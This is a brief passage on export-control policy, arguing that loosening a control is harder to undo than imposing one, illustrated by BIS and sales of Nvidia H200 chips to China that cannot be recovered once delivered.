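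Relaxing an export control can be harder to reverse than imposing one. BIS could stop sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China with a letter that took effect the same day, but it could not recover the chips already delivered, and their owners could keep training models on them for years.
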